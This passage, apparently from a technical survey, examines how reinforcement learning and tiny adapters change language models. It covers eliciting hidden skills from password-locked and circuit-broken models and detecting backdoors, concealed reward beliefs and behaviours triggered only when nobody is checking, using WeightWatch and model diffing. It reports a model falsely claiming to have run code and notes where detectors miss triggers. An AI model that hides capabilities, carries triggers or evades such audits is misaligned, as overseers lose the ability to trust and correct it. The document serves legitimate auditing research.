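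Reinforcement learning usually moves the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning does, which is a simpler reason for the contrast between them. In the released models Shiromani measured, the supervised stages changed the weights by about 15% of their overall size, and reinforcement learning changed them by about 0.1%.

### The three-gate account

Rounding explains why so few weights change from one step to the next, but it can't fully explain why so many look the same after a whole run. Over 1,000 steps of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 would move by 0.003 if every step went the same way, nearly 40 times the distance needed to look changed. If the steps were in random directions, it would typically move by about 0.0001, and roughly half of such weights would still look unchanged at the end. Whether a weight looks changed after a run therefore depends on how consistently training pushes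 it in one direction.

Zhu and colleagues explain which weights visibly change by three successive "gates":

1. Each step can change the model's behaviour only slightly. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers and makes the better ones somewhat more likely. If the output probabilities move by at most $K$ (measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), the weights can move by at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$. Here $\mu$ is the lowest curvature of that divergence in any direction the update can take.
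2. The structure of the pretrained weight matrices determines where the change goes. It mostly avoids the directions in which a matrix has its strongest effect and goes into directions with low curvature.
3. Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so the remaining ones look like a sparse pattern.

Zhu and colleagues tested the second gate by identifying the "principal" weights, the largest entries in an approximation of each matrix that keeps only its strongest directions. Visible changes fell on these weights less often than chance would predict, and on small weights more often. Reinforcement learning also left each matrix's strongest directions nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning rotated them considerably.

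They also rotated some of the matrices inside two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. If $A$ and $B$ are two matrices that the model applies one after the other and $R$ is a rotation, then

$$(AR)(R^\top B) = AB$$

because $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix. After training, the positions of the changed weights in the altered layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance. In the other layers, the match stayed high.

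These results fit the account, but most of them also have a simpler explanation. After rounding, a small change is more likely to show in a small weight than in a large one. Principal weights are probably larger than average, so rounding alone would make the visible changes look concentrated in small, non-principal weights. Rounding would also explain the rotation result, because rotating a matrix moves its small entries to new places. It could explain part of the overlap between Mukherjee and colleagues' runs too, since runs from the same model start with the same small weights. The strongest directions may have stayed in place because reinforcement learning changed the weights so little.

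Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on counting visible changes. They trained only the principal half of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and then only the other half. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four maths tests was 53.8% with the principal half trained, 55.4% with the other half, and 57.4% with all weights trained. This supports their view that the non-principal weights are better suited to reinforcement learning, but the difference between the halves is small. It may also partly reflect rounding, because changes to large weights take longer to reach the version of the model that generates the training answers.

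### Unchanged weights are still in use

Like the weights that LoRA freezes, the unchanged weights still help to compute the model's outputs, so these results don't show that they are idle. Mukherjee and colleagues also note that a sparse change to a model doesn't make the model itself sparse.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights of 0.80 and −0.50 and receives inputs of 1.00 and 1.61. Its weighted sum is −0.005, so it outputs zero. If training raises the first weight to 0.81, the sum becomes 0.005 and the neuron fires. The second weight hasn't changed, but it still helps determine when the neuron fires. Setting the second weight to zero would raise the sum to 0.81.

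The experiments with frozen weights did not test whether the unchanged weights were spare. To test that, researchers would have to remove those weights or train them on something else, then check whether the model's existing skills survived.

The results also don't show that reinforcement learning wrote new behaviour into idle weights. Later work by some of the original group suggests the opposite. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive a model's outputs are to each weight. For weight $i$, with $p$ the probability the model gives to one of its own answers, the sensitivity is

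$$F_i = \text{average of } \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

They prove that a weight's expected gradient is at most $\sqrt{F_i}$ times a factor that depends on the training signal. The weights of a dead neuron have $F_i = 0$, so they get no gradient, as in the earlier analysis of ReLU.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the learning signal was strongest in the most sensitive weights, which already had a large influence on the outputs. The most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance. Training only the most sensitive 5% gave almost as much improvement as training every weight.

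This need not contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that changes avoid the most influential parts of a matrix, because the two groups measured different things. Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, so the weights with the largest gradients aren't necessarily the ones that visibly change. Neither group tested whether the changed weights belonged to neurons that had been dormant before training.

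### Merging two models trained separately

Merging experiments show more directly that the changed and unchanged weights depend on each other. Merging combines two models trained from the same starting weights, usually by averaging their weights or adding both sets of weight changes to the starting weights. If each training run had stored its new skill in a separate idle part of the network, merging should preserve both skills reasonably well.

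Wu and colleagues merged two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, one for maths and one for coding. About 66% of the weights had changed in neither model, 15% in only one and 18% in both. The two models had moved only 2% of the weights in opposite directions. Even so, the averaged model's accuracy on a coding test was 15.2%, compared with 36.6% for the coding model and 32.9% for the maths model.

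Two 7-billion-parameter maths models gave a similar result. Their average accuracy on a set of competition problems was 76.3%, but the merged model scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model both had started from. Halving each model's changes would weaken the improvements, but it wouldn't by itself make the merged model worse than the starting model. Merging two supervised models of the same size raised accuracy from an average of 58.5% to 71.9%. Merging a pair of smaller supervised models, however, lowered accuracy on these problems.

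Wu and colleagues found that the weight changes from separate reinforcement learning runs were nearly perpendicular. This is compatible with the overlap Mukherjee and colleagues reported, because two runs can change many of the same weights by unrelated amounts. The near-perpendicularity isn't strong evidence of separate mechanisms, since unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

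When two changes conflicted, Wu and colleagues got better results by keeping the one its own model was more sensitive to. Together with two other adjustments, this raised the merged 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 70.8%, slightly below the starting model's. Conflicts between individual weights therefore explain only part of the damage. A change may also stop helping when training has altered some of the surrounding weights.

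## Skills unlocked by training a handful of numbers

Reinforcement learning can change what a language model does while moving its weights very little. Researchers have found that training just a dozen or so numbers can be enough for school maths. A change that small can't hold much new knowledge, so the model probably had most of the skill already. A model doesn't need spare capacity to gain a skill this way. Skills that a model doesn't already have take far more training, but a shortage of capacity doesn't seem to be the obstacle there either.

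### Training parameters picked at random

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models while allowing only a few randomly chosen parameters to change. They compared the result with full fine-tuning by the share of the gap it recovered:

$$R = \frac{\text{score with few parameters trained} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score after full fine-tuning} - \text{starting score}}$$

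Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For example, if full fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 80%, a model that reaches 60% has recovered half of the improvement. The pattern held for several model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and for different kinds of task.

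A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. If we draw such a curve against the logarithm of the number of parameters $N$, it has the form

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + (N_0/N)^k}$$

where $N_0$ is the number that recovers half the gap and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. For illustration, suppose 100 parameters recover half the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, which makes $k$ about 0.64. Then 10 parameters would recover 19%, 1,000 would recover 81%, and reaching 99% would take about 130,000. Most of the trained parameters would go towards the last few per cent.

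The researchers picked the parameters at random rather than looking for idle ones. Training so few random parameters should rarely have worked if the gains had depended on finding unused parts of the network. But "up to half" describes the best cases, and some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format.

### How TinyLoRA works

An ordinary low-rank adapter can't be this small. Even at its smallest setting, an adapter for Llama-3-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a version called TinyLoRA that can have as few as one. To each weight matrix $W$ it adds the product

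$$U S M V^\top, \quad \text{where } M = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The method has three steps:

1. Find the two input directions that $W$ amplifies most (the columns of $V$), the output directions it sends them to (the columns of $U$), and the two strengths (the diagonal of $S$).
2. Draw $u$ random 2 × 2 matrices $P_i$ and keep them fixed.
3. Train only the multipliers $v_i$. Several weight matrices can share the same multipliers.

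Suppose the two strengths are 10 and 6, the single multiplier is 0.02, and the top-right entry of its random matrix is 0.5. The original matrix sends a signal along the second input direction only to the second output direction, at strength 6. After the update, the matrix also sends that signal to the first output direction, at strength 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1. The other three entries make similar small changes.

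TinyLoRA trains only a few multipliers, but its update changes nearly every weight in each matrix, in a pattern the multipliers control. The update acts only through the matrix's strongest directions, so it can't add anything in directions the matrix barely uses. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves these strongest directions nearly unchanged, but training can evidently improve a model through them too.

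### What 13 numbers achieved

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training makes the better ones more likely. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes in bfloat16), the model answered 91% of the test problems correctly, and with 120 it answered 95%.

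The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two figures for the model's starting accuracy. The figure in the text is 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table lists 88.2% for the same model and 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter version. If the higher figure is right, training 13 numbers added only about three points.

Harder tests give clearer evidence. Morris and colleagues also trained the model on more difficult problems and tested it on six sets, four of which appear here:

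| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 numbers recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovered 87%. The first and last rows come from another group's report, so differences in testing may account for part of the gaps. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so going from 3.3% to 16.7% means solving five instead of one.

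In one experiment, training a single number also raised GSM8K accuracy by about five points, to nearly 82%. A bfloat16 number can take at most 65,536 values, so training could only choose among that many versions of the model, all made by scaling the same random change to the weights. This choice could add almost no information about how to solve word problems, so versions of the model that solve more of them must be common close to the original weights.

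### Why supervised training needed more

Training the same 13 numbers with supervised fine-tuning brought the model to only 83% on GSM8K, and training 120 brought it to 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, and it worked best with at least a million trained numbers.

Morris and colleagues explain this by the amount of information the model has to absorb under each method. In supervised training, the model has to predict every token of somebody else's solution, including wording that is irrelevant to getting the answer right. A 200-token solution with an average loss of one bit per token contains 200 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and the only outside information is whether each answer is correct, which is at most one bit per attempt. Four attempts at a problem therefore provide at most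 four bits, all about correctness.

This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own correct answers changed far fewer weights than training on unfamiliar text. It also suggests that the contrast may depend more on where the solutions came from than on reinforcement learning itself. Morris and colleagues didn't test supervised training on the model's own correct solutions, and they acknowledge that the results might differ there.

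### Had the models already learned the maths?

Training thirteen numbers worked much less well outside the Qwen family. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. When the researchers trained 100 numbers in 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama 60%.

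One explanation is that Qwen had seen similar problems, or even the test problems, during pretraining, and Morris and colleagues cite evidence for this from other work. If so, part of the gain could be easier recall of familiar problems rather than better reasoning. They also suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training mainly changed the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer, which is known to help with maths. Models with more trained numbers did write longer solutions. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the training brought out something the model had learned in pretraining.

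Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance, while very small updates did little for the smallest models. This may be because larger models learned more of the skill in pretraining. All these experiments were on maths, so training equally few numbers may not be enough in other subjects.

A later experiment shows that this kind of training requires little searching. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with a trial-and-error search that needs no gradients. Their program sets TinyLoRA's multipliers, counts how many practice problems the model solves, and uses all the scores so far to choose the next values. They compared the two methods on ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families.

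With up to four trained numbers, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning while using about 30% of the computation. When the goal was accuracy with the model always choosing its most likely next token, the search needed about 2,000 attempted solutions, on average over the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to overtake the final result that reinforcement learning reached with 101,000. Each attempt is either right or wrong, so 2,000 attempts provide at most 2,000 bits of feedback.

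The search was clearly ahead on Qwen2.5-7B in several comparisons. On the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models, the two methods scored within about two points of each other on the main tests. That alone doesn't show that those models improved much, since the scores would also be close if neither method had helped much.

### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters only indirectly measures how much a model has learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the bits of useful information that a model takes from its training examples. All four researchers also worked on the study with randomly chosen parameters.

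A model's loss on an example, measured in bits, is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct answer. A probability of 25% means a loss of 2 bits, and 87% means 0.2 bits. The loss is also the length of the message needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model. If Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, and both train their copies of the model on each answer before she sends the next, the messages get shorter as the models improve, and Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice.

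Some of each message would have been needed even with the final model, because that model still isn't certain of the answers. Subtracting this part leaves the excess description length (EDL):

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples. Memorising random labels gives an EDL of about zero, because it doesn't help the model predict new labels.

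If a model's loss falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.2 over 10 examples, its average loss during the fall is 1.1 bits. That is 0.9 above the final loss, so the EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the same fall takes 1,000 examples, the EDL is 900 bits. Both models start and finish with the same loss, but the second needed 100 times as much information, so its training looks like teaching, while the first model's looks like elicitation.

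A small EDL isn't enough to identify elicitation, though, because a model that has barely started learning also has a small EDL. The table extends the example to other amounts of training data, assuming the loss stays at 0.2 after reaching it. All figures are in bits.

| Training examples | Fast learner: final loss | Fast learner: EDL | EDL per example | Slow learner: final loss | Slow learner: EDL | EDL per example |
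|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.09 | 1.82 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.009 | 0.2 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.0009 | 0.2 | 900 | 0.09 |

With 100 examples, both models have an EDL of 9 bits, but one has learned the task and the other has hardly improved. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how the EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. In elicitation, this value falls from the start because the first few examples supply nearly everything the model needs. In teaching, it can rise at first, as it does here up to 1,000 examples for the model that learns slowly.

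They explain the rise with a task made up of $K$ separate concepts, where the model can handle a concept only after seeing an example of it. Early on, most test questions involve concepts the model hasn't seen, so its final loss stays high and little counts as learned. The EDL per example peaks at about $1.79K$ examples. For 100 concepts, that would be about 180 examples, by which point the model has seen roughly 83 of the concepts.

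The difference is one of degree, since the fast learner's EDL per example would also rise at first on datasets of fewer than 10 examples. EDL also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, and learning the answer format can add bits early on that are unrelated to the skill. It applies only to supervised training so far, so it doesn't directly cover the TinyLoRA results with reinforcement learning.

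### Teaching part of a skill first

*Bits That Count* (2026) found in experiments on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension that eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance.

The most convincing experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in ordinary notation, cut the information it later needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. The target task then showed the pattern of elicitation instead of teaching. Because the researchers had added the missing skill themselves, this is good evidence that EDL reflects what a model already knows. It also means that a skill that has to be taught today may only need to be elicited after other training, even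 training that looks unrelated.

However, fewer bits don't always mean fewer trained numbers. Small adapters started to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained number when eliciting a skill, but only above 1 bit when teaching one. The teaching threshold is closer to the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for stored facts. At the adapters' rates, eliciting a skill with 9 bits would take 90 to 900 trained numbers, and teaching one with 900 bits would take up to 900. So we can't tell whether a skill was elicited or taught just from how many numbers were trained. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theory that explains the thresholds.

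### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain whether a skill was there before fine-tuning. Researchers get around this by deliberately hiding a skill in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code as badly as a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Supervised fine-tuning on a few good examples, without the password, recovered most of the model's coding ability, and so did reinforcement learning.

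In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden skills harder to recover. Besides password-locked models, they built models with circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal activations on a chosen subject unless the password is present. They then tried to recover the skills with methods including prompting and fine-tuning.

The results depended on the task and on how the skill had been hidden. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, many methods worked on the password-locked models. The circuit-broken models were somewhat harder, but combining methods still worked fairly well. On programming problems, which require a model to write a whole solution, Hofstätter and colleagues could recover the circuit-broken models' skill only by training them on the task or training them not to refuse, so a tester who used only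 prompts would have concluded that these models couldn't program.

A skill can be present and still take some training to bring out, so failed prompting is weak evidence that the skill is absent. But these skills were hidden by a short extra round of training, which may be easier to undo than whatever hides a skill in an ordinary model.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this idea to test models for hidden behaviours. They trained five models to behave badly in different ways, such as agreeing with faulty reasoning, but only when the instructions implied that nobody was checking the answers. Five control models always behaved well. The team tried ten ways of prompting the models to provoke the bad behaviour, and none could tell the two groups apart.

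The researchers then fine-tuned 5% of each model's trainable parameters on open examples of the bad behaviour, with no mention of checking. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit took it up more strongly than its control. The test works only with an intermediate number of trainable parameters. With too few, neither model learned the behaviour, and with all of them, both did.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of an adapter produced 64% as many false claims as training the whole adapter, but it produced neither of the other two behaviours.

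This test detects a model's inclinations rather than its abilities. Gemma3-27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so openly from 5% of an adapter. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek, although it presumably knew Greek well. So a behaviour can take a lot of training to bring out even when the model has all the knowledge it needs. The test also requires examples of the behaviour the tester is looking for, and Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

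### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

If elicitation takes little training because the model already has the knowledge, a model that never had it should be much harder to change. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text on hazardous biology. The filtered models did as well as ordinary ones on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what existing protections added after pretraining could withstand.

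Unlearning, a kind of training meant to erase knowledge from a trained model, often leaves much of that knowledge in place. Kane and colleagues cite work by Bruce Lee and others (2025) in which a few steps of fine-tuning brought back behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. In this respect, unlearned models resemble the password-locked models much more than the filtered ones. A model whose knowledge has been suppressed can do as badly on a test as one that never learned the subject, but it can regain the skill far more easily than the other can learn it.

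The filtered models had enough capacity to learn the subject, since models of the same size and design learned it when the text about it was left in the training data. The filtered models lacked the many examples, spread through pretraining, that the others learned from. They could still use information on the subject when it appeared in the prompt, so keeping it out of the weights is only a partial safeguard.

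### What a model can already reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the difference between eliciting and creating a capability depends on which behaviours a model can practically produce before training. Because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, they count only the behaviours it can produce within a limited budget of sampling and search, which they call its "accessible support". Training that makes these behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that brings new ones within reach is creation. Supervised training and reinforcement learning can each do both.

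Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, $R(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible new probability is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose correct solutions earn a reward of 1, others earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct solution by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the model originally succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, it would now succeed 96% of the time. Anyone who had sampled the original model a few thousand times would have seen this skill, though it would look new after training. If the original chance was one in a trillion, it would rise only to about one in 45 million. In practice training wouldn't get even that far, because it would never come across a correct solution to reward.

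Whether a solution is within reach also depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a solution takes four consecutive steps, and the model gets each one right once in 1,000 attempts. It would solve the whole problem once in a trillion attempts, so rewarding only the final answer would teach it nothing. But if each step earned its own reward, training could raise the success rate on each to 96%, and the model would get all four right about 84% of the time. Li and Liu count crossing such barriers, through search, tools or new information, as a way to create capabilities.

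Li and Liu's boundary is therefore not sharp, because it moves with the number of attempts a tester allows. They offer it as a way of thinking about the question rather than a quantity with a single correct measurement. But it explains the gains from training a few numbers better than spare capacity does. Such training can make a rare behaviour common even if the network has no idle parts, because the weights that produce the behaviour already work.

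### Room is rarely the limit

Eliciting a skill uses almost none of a model's storage capacity. Thirteen bfloat16 numbers hold 208 bits, and even the 900 bits in the teaching example would be a negligible share of the billions of bits that a model of this size can store.

Learning a large body of new knowledge may exceed a model's capacity, particularly if the model also has to keep everything it knew before, as Marek and colleagues found with a very small, heavily trained model. But most skills added by a modest fine-tuning run need far less capacity. A model more often lacks a skill because nobody has tried to bring it out, or because there are too few examples to learn it from.

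Counting dormant neurons or removable layers therefore wouldn't have predicted any of the gains in this section. The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect either, since an update of 26 bytes raised one model's average score on maths tests by about ten points. For the same reason, a legal threshold based on how much computing a modification used could miss changes of this kind. Testers can only find out how easily a model could gain a skill by trying to bring it out, which for tasks with long answers means training the model as well as prompting it.

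## Finding what fine-tuning changed by comparing two models

Testers can try to bring out only the skills they have thought of. When nobody knows what to test for, an auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with the version it came from to find what changed, which researchers call model diffing. It often reveals the subject of narrow fine-tuning, and one method detects most instances of a hidden behaviour. It reveals much less after broad training, and it doesn't measure how good the model has become at anything.

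### How WeightWatch works

Much of this research uses backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, much like the skills of the password-locked models. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find the behaviour by prompting. Searching for unusual activations is also difficult, because it requires examples of prompts that contain the trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried a standard method for finding the main patterns in a set of activations. It separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when the data included 313 prompts with the trigger, but not when it included 10.

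Their own method, WeightWatch, gets its directions from the weights, so it needs no examples of the trigger. For a weight matrix $W$, the difference between the two models splits into a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to an input pattern $v_i$ by adding something to the output in the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the strongest changes that fine-tuning made. The method then works as follows:

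1. Compute $\Delta W$ for the last matrix of every attention block and every feed-forward block, since these matrices write into the residual stream.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions $u_i$ of each matrix, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)
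4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

Suppose the similarity with one direction stays between −0.08 and 0.12 over the first 100,000 inputs. If a token in the next input reaches 0.31, WeightWatch flags that input and extends the range to 0.31. A later input that reaches 0.30 falls within the new range and gets no flag from this direction, so the first flag may be the only one.

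### What WeightWatch caught

The table shows how many inputs WeightWatch flagged by the time the model had finished its answer. For the backdoored models, these are inputs with the trigger. For the unlearned models, they are questions on the subject that training was supposed to remove.

| How the model was changed | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, low-rank adapter (four models) | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
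| Backdoor with three alternative triggers, low-rank adapter | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained (three kinds) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning (five models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Circuit breaking on harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which omits the 67% result for the adapter model. They attribute that low figure to two of the model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with three rare words as triggers, WeightWatch still flagged only 70%. That model was somewhat incoherent, so the result isn't a reliable test of their explanation.

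Of these models, the unlearned ones are the most similar to models with latent capabilities. An auditor who sees a flag on a question about Harry Potter can learn that fine-tuning changed how the model handles the subject, but not whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

Separating the change into directions seems to matter. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging inputs using only the distance between the two models' activations. At a 2% false alarm rate, this caught 97% of triggered prompts in one of the five reinforcement learning models but only 12% in another. Training had also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, and in some of them that change was larger than the one from the backdoor.

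The method also depends on having the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, they still caught every triggered input in two of those five models. In another, they caught 7% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary ones, which is worse than flagging inputs at random.

### How many false alarms to expect

There is a simple upper limit on WeightWatch's false alarms. Suppose $n-1$ ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction, and the next input is of the same kind. Each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability $1/n$. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

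$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions. After 100,000 inputs, the limit is 2 × 1,280 / 100,000, or about 2.6%. After a million, it is about 0.26%.

Actual rates can be much lower, because the formula counts each direction separately, and an input that is extreme in one direction is often extreme in others too. In the backdoor tests, the ranges came from about 45,000 conversations, so the limit was over 5%, but the measured rate stayed below 1%.

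The formula assumes that new inputs resemble the old ones. If a service opens in a new country, users may write in a language that the ranges don't cover, and false alarms could rise well above the limit. Even at a rate of 0.5%, a service with a million inputs a day would raise 5,000 false alarms. If 50 of that day's inputs used the hidden behaviour and the method caught all of them, only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

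### Reading the training topic from activations

WeightWatch reacts to a hidden behaviour only when somebody triggers it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that text unrelated to the fine-tuning can be enough to reveal its subject. They ran both versions of a model on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations at each position $j$:

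$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big)$$

They then translated this average into words, mainly by inserting it into a short prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions, which made the answers resemble the training data.

For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". A second model was trained on lists of numbers shaped by another model's preference for cats, and it acquired that preference. Its words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although a person reading the training data would have seen only numbers.

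The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one was the cat model. GPT-5 served as the auditor. It received the words and the altered answers, and could ask both versions of the model five questions. Another language model graded GPT-5's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

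The auditor identified at least the broad subject (grade 2) for 91% of the models and reached grade 4 for 30%. An auditor that could only chat with the models reached those grades for 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions. The auditor still identified the subject for 82% when it had the words and altered answers but could not ask any questions.

These traces seem to come from overfitting. The examples in such a training set are all about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by favouring that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the activations, three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

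Mixing other text into the training data therefore weakened the trace. Adding even 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts reduced the trace considerably, and with 40,000 added texts the auditor's average grade no longer rose above 2. One model, Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well with the added text. This effect was much smaller in the other two models, so a model can keep most of what it learned while the trace fades.

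Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none after ordinary chat tuning, which is a broad form of training. This seriously limits the method's use for finding new abilities, because improving a model in many subjects at once is unlikely to leave one clear theme.

### Comparing output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip the internal activations and compare only the scores that the two versions give to each possible next token. For token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is

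$$\Delta^v(x) = \text{score}_{\text{after}}(v \mid x) - \text{score}_{\text{before}}(v \mid x)$$

With the recommended settings, the method uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks every token by the number of lists that include it. A token can rank high even if the model would almost never write it, because a rise from a very low score counts as much as an equal rise from a high one.

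This worked better than activation differences at every mixture of fine-tuning data and other text they tried, up to twice as much other text as fine-tuning data. They also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards and then trained to conceal them. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate.

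Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and would have to work out which belief each one reflected. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. Tokens for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

More elaborate methods haven't clearly outperformed simple ones. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a shared dictionary of directions for both models' activations, so an auditor can look for entries that only one model uses. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning and found directions that caused the new behaviour in ten models, but their method only matched the simpler alternatives that use no dictionary. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026),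 in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences in plain words did about as well as a dictionary method and tended to find more abstract differences.

### Any fine-tuning leaves a trace

Comparing two models can show that one was fine-tuned without revealing anything hidden. To check for this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, paired each backdoored model with a control trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. All the models were fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B.

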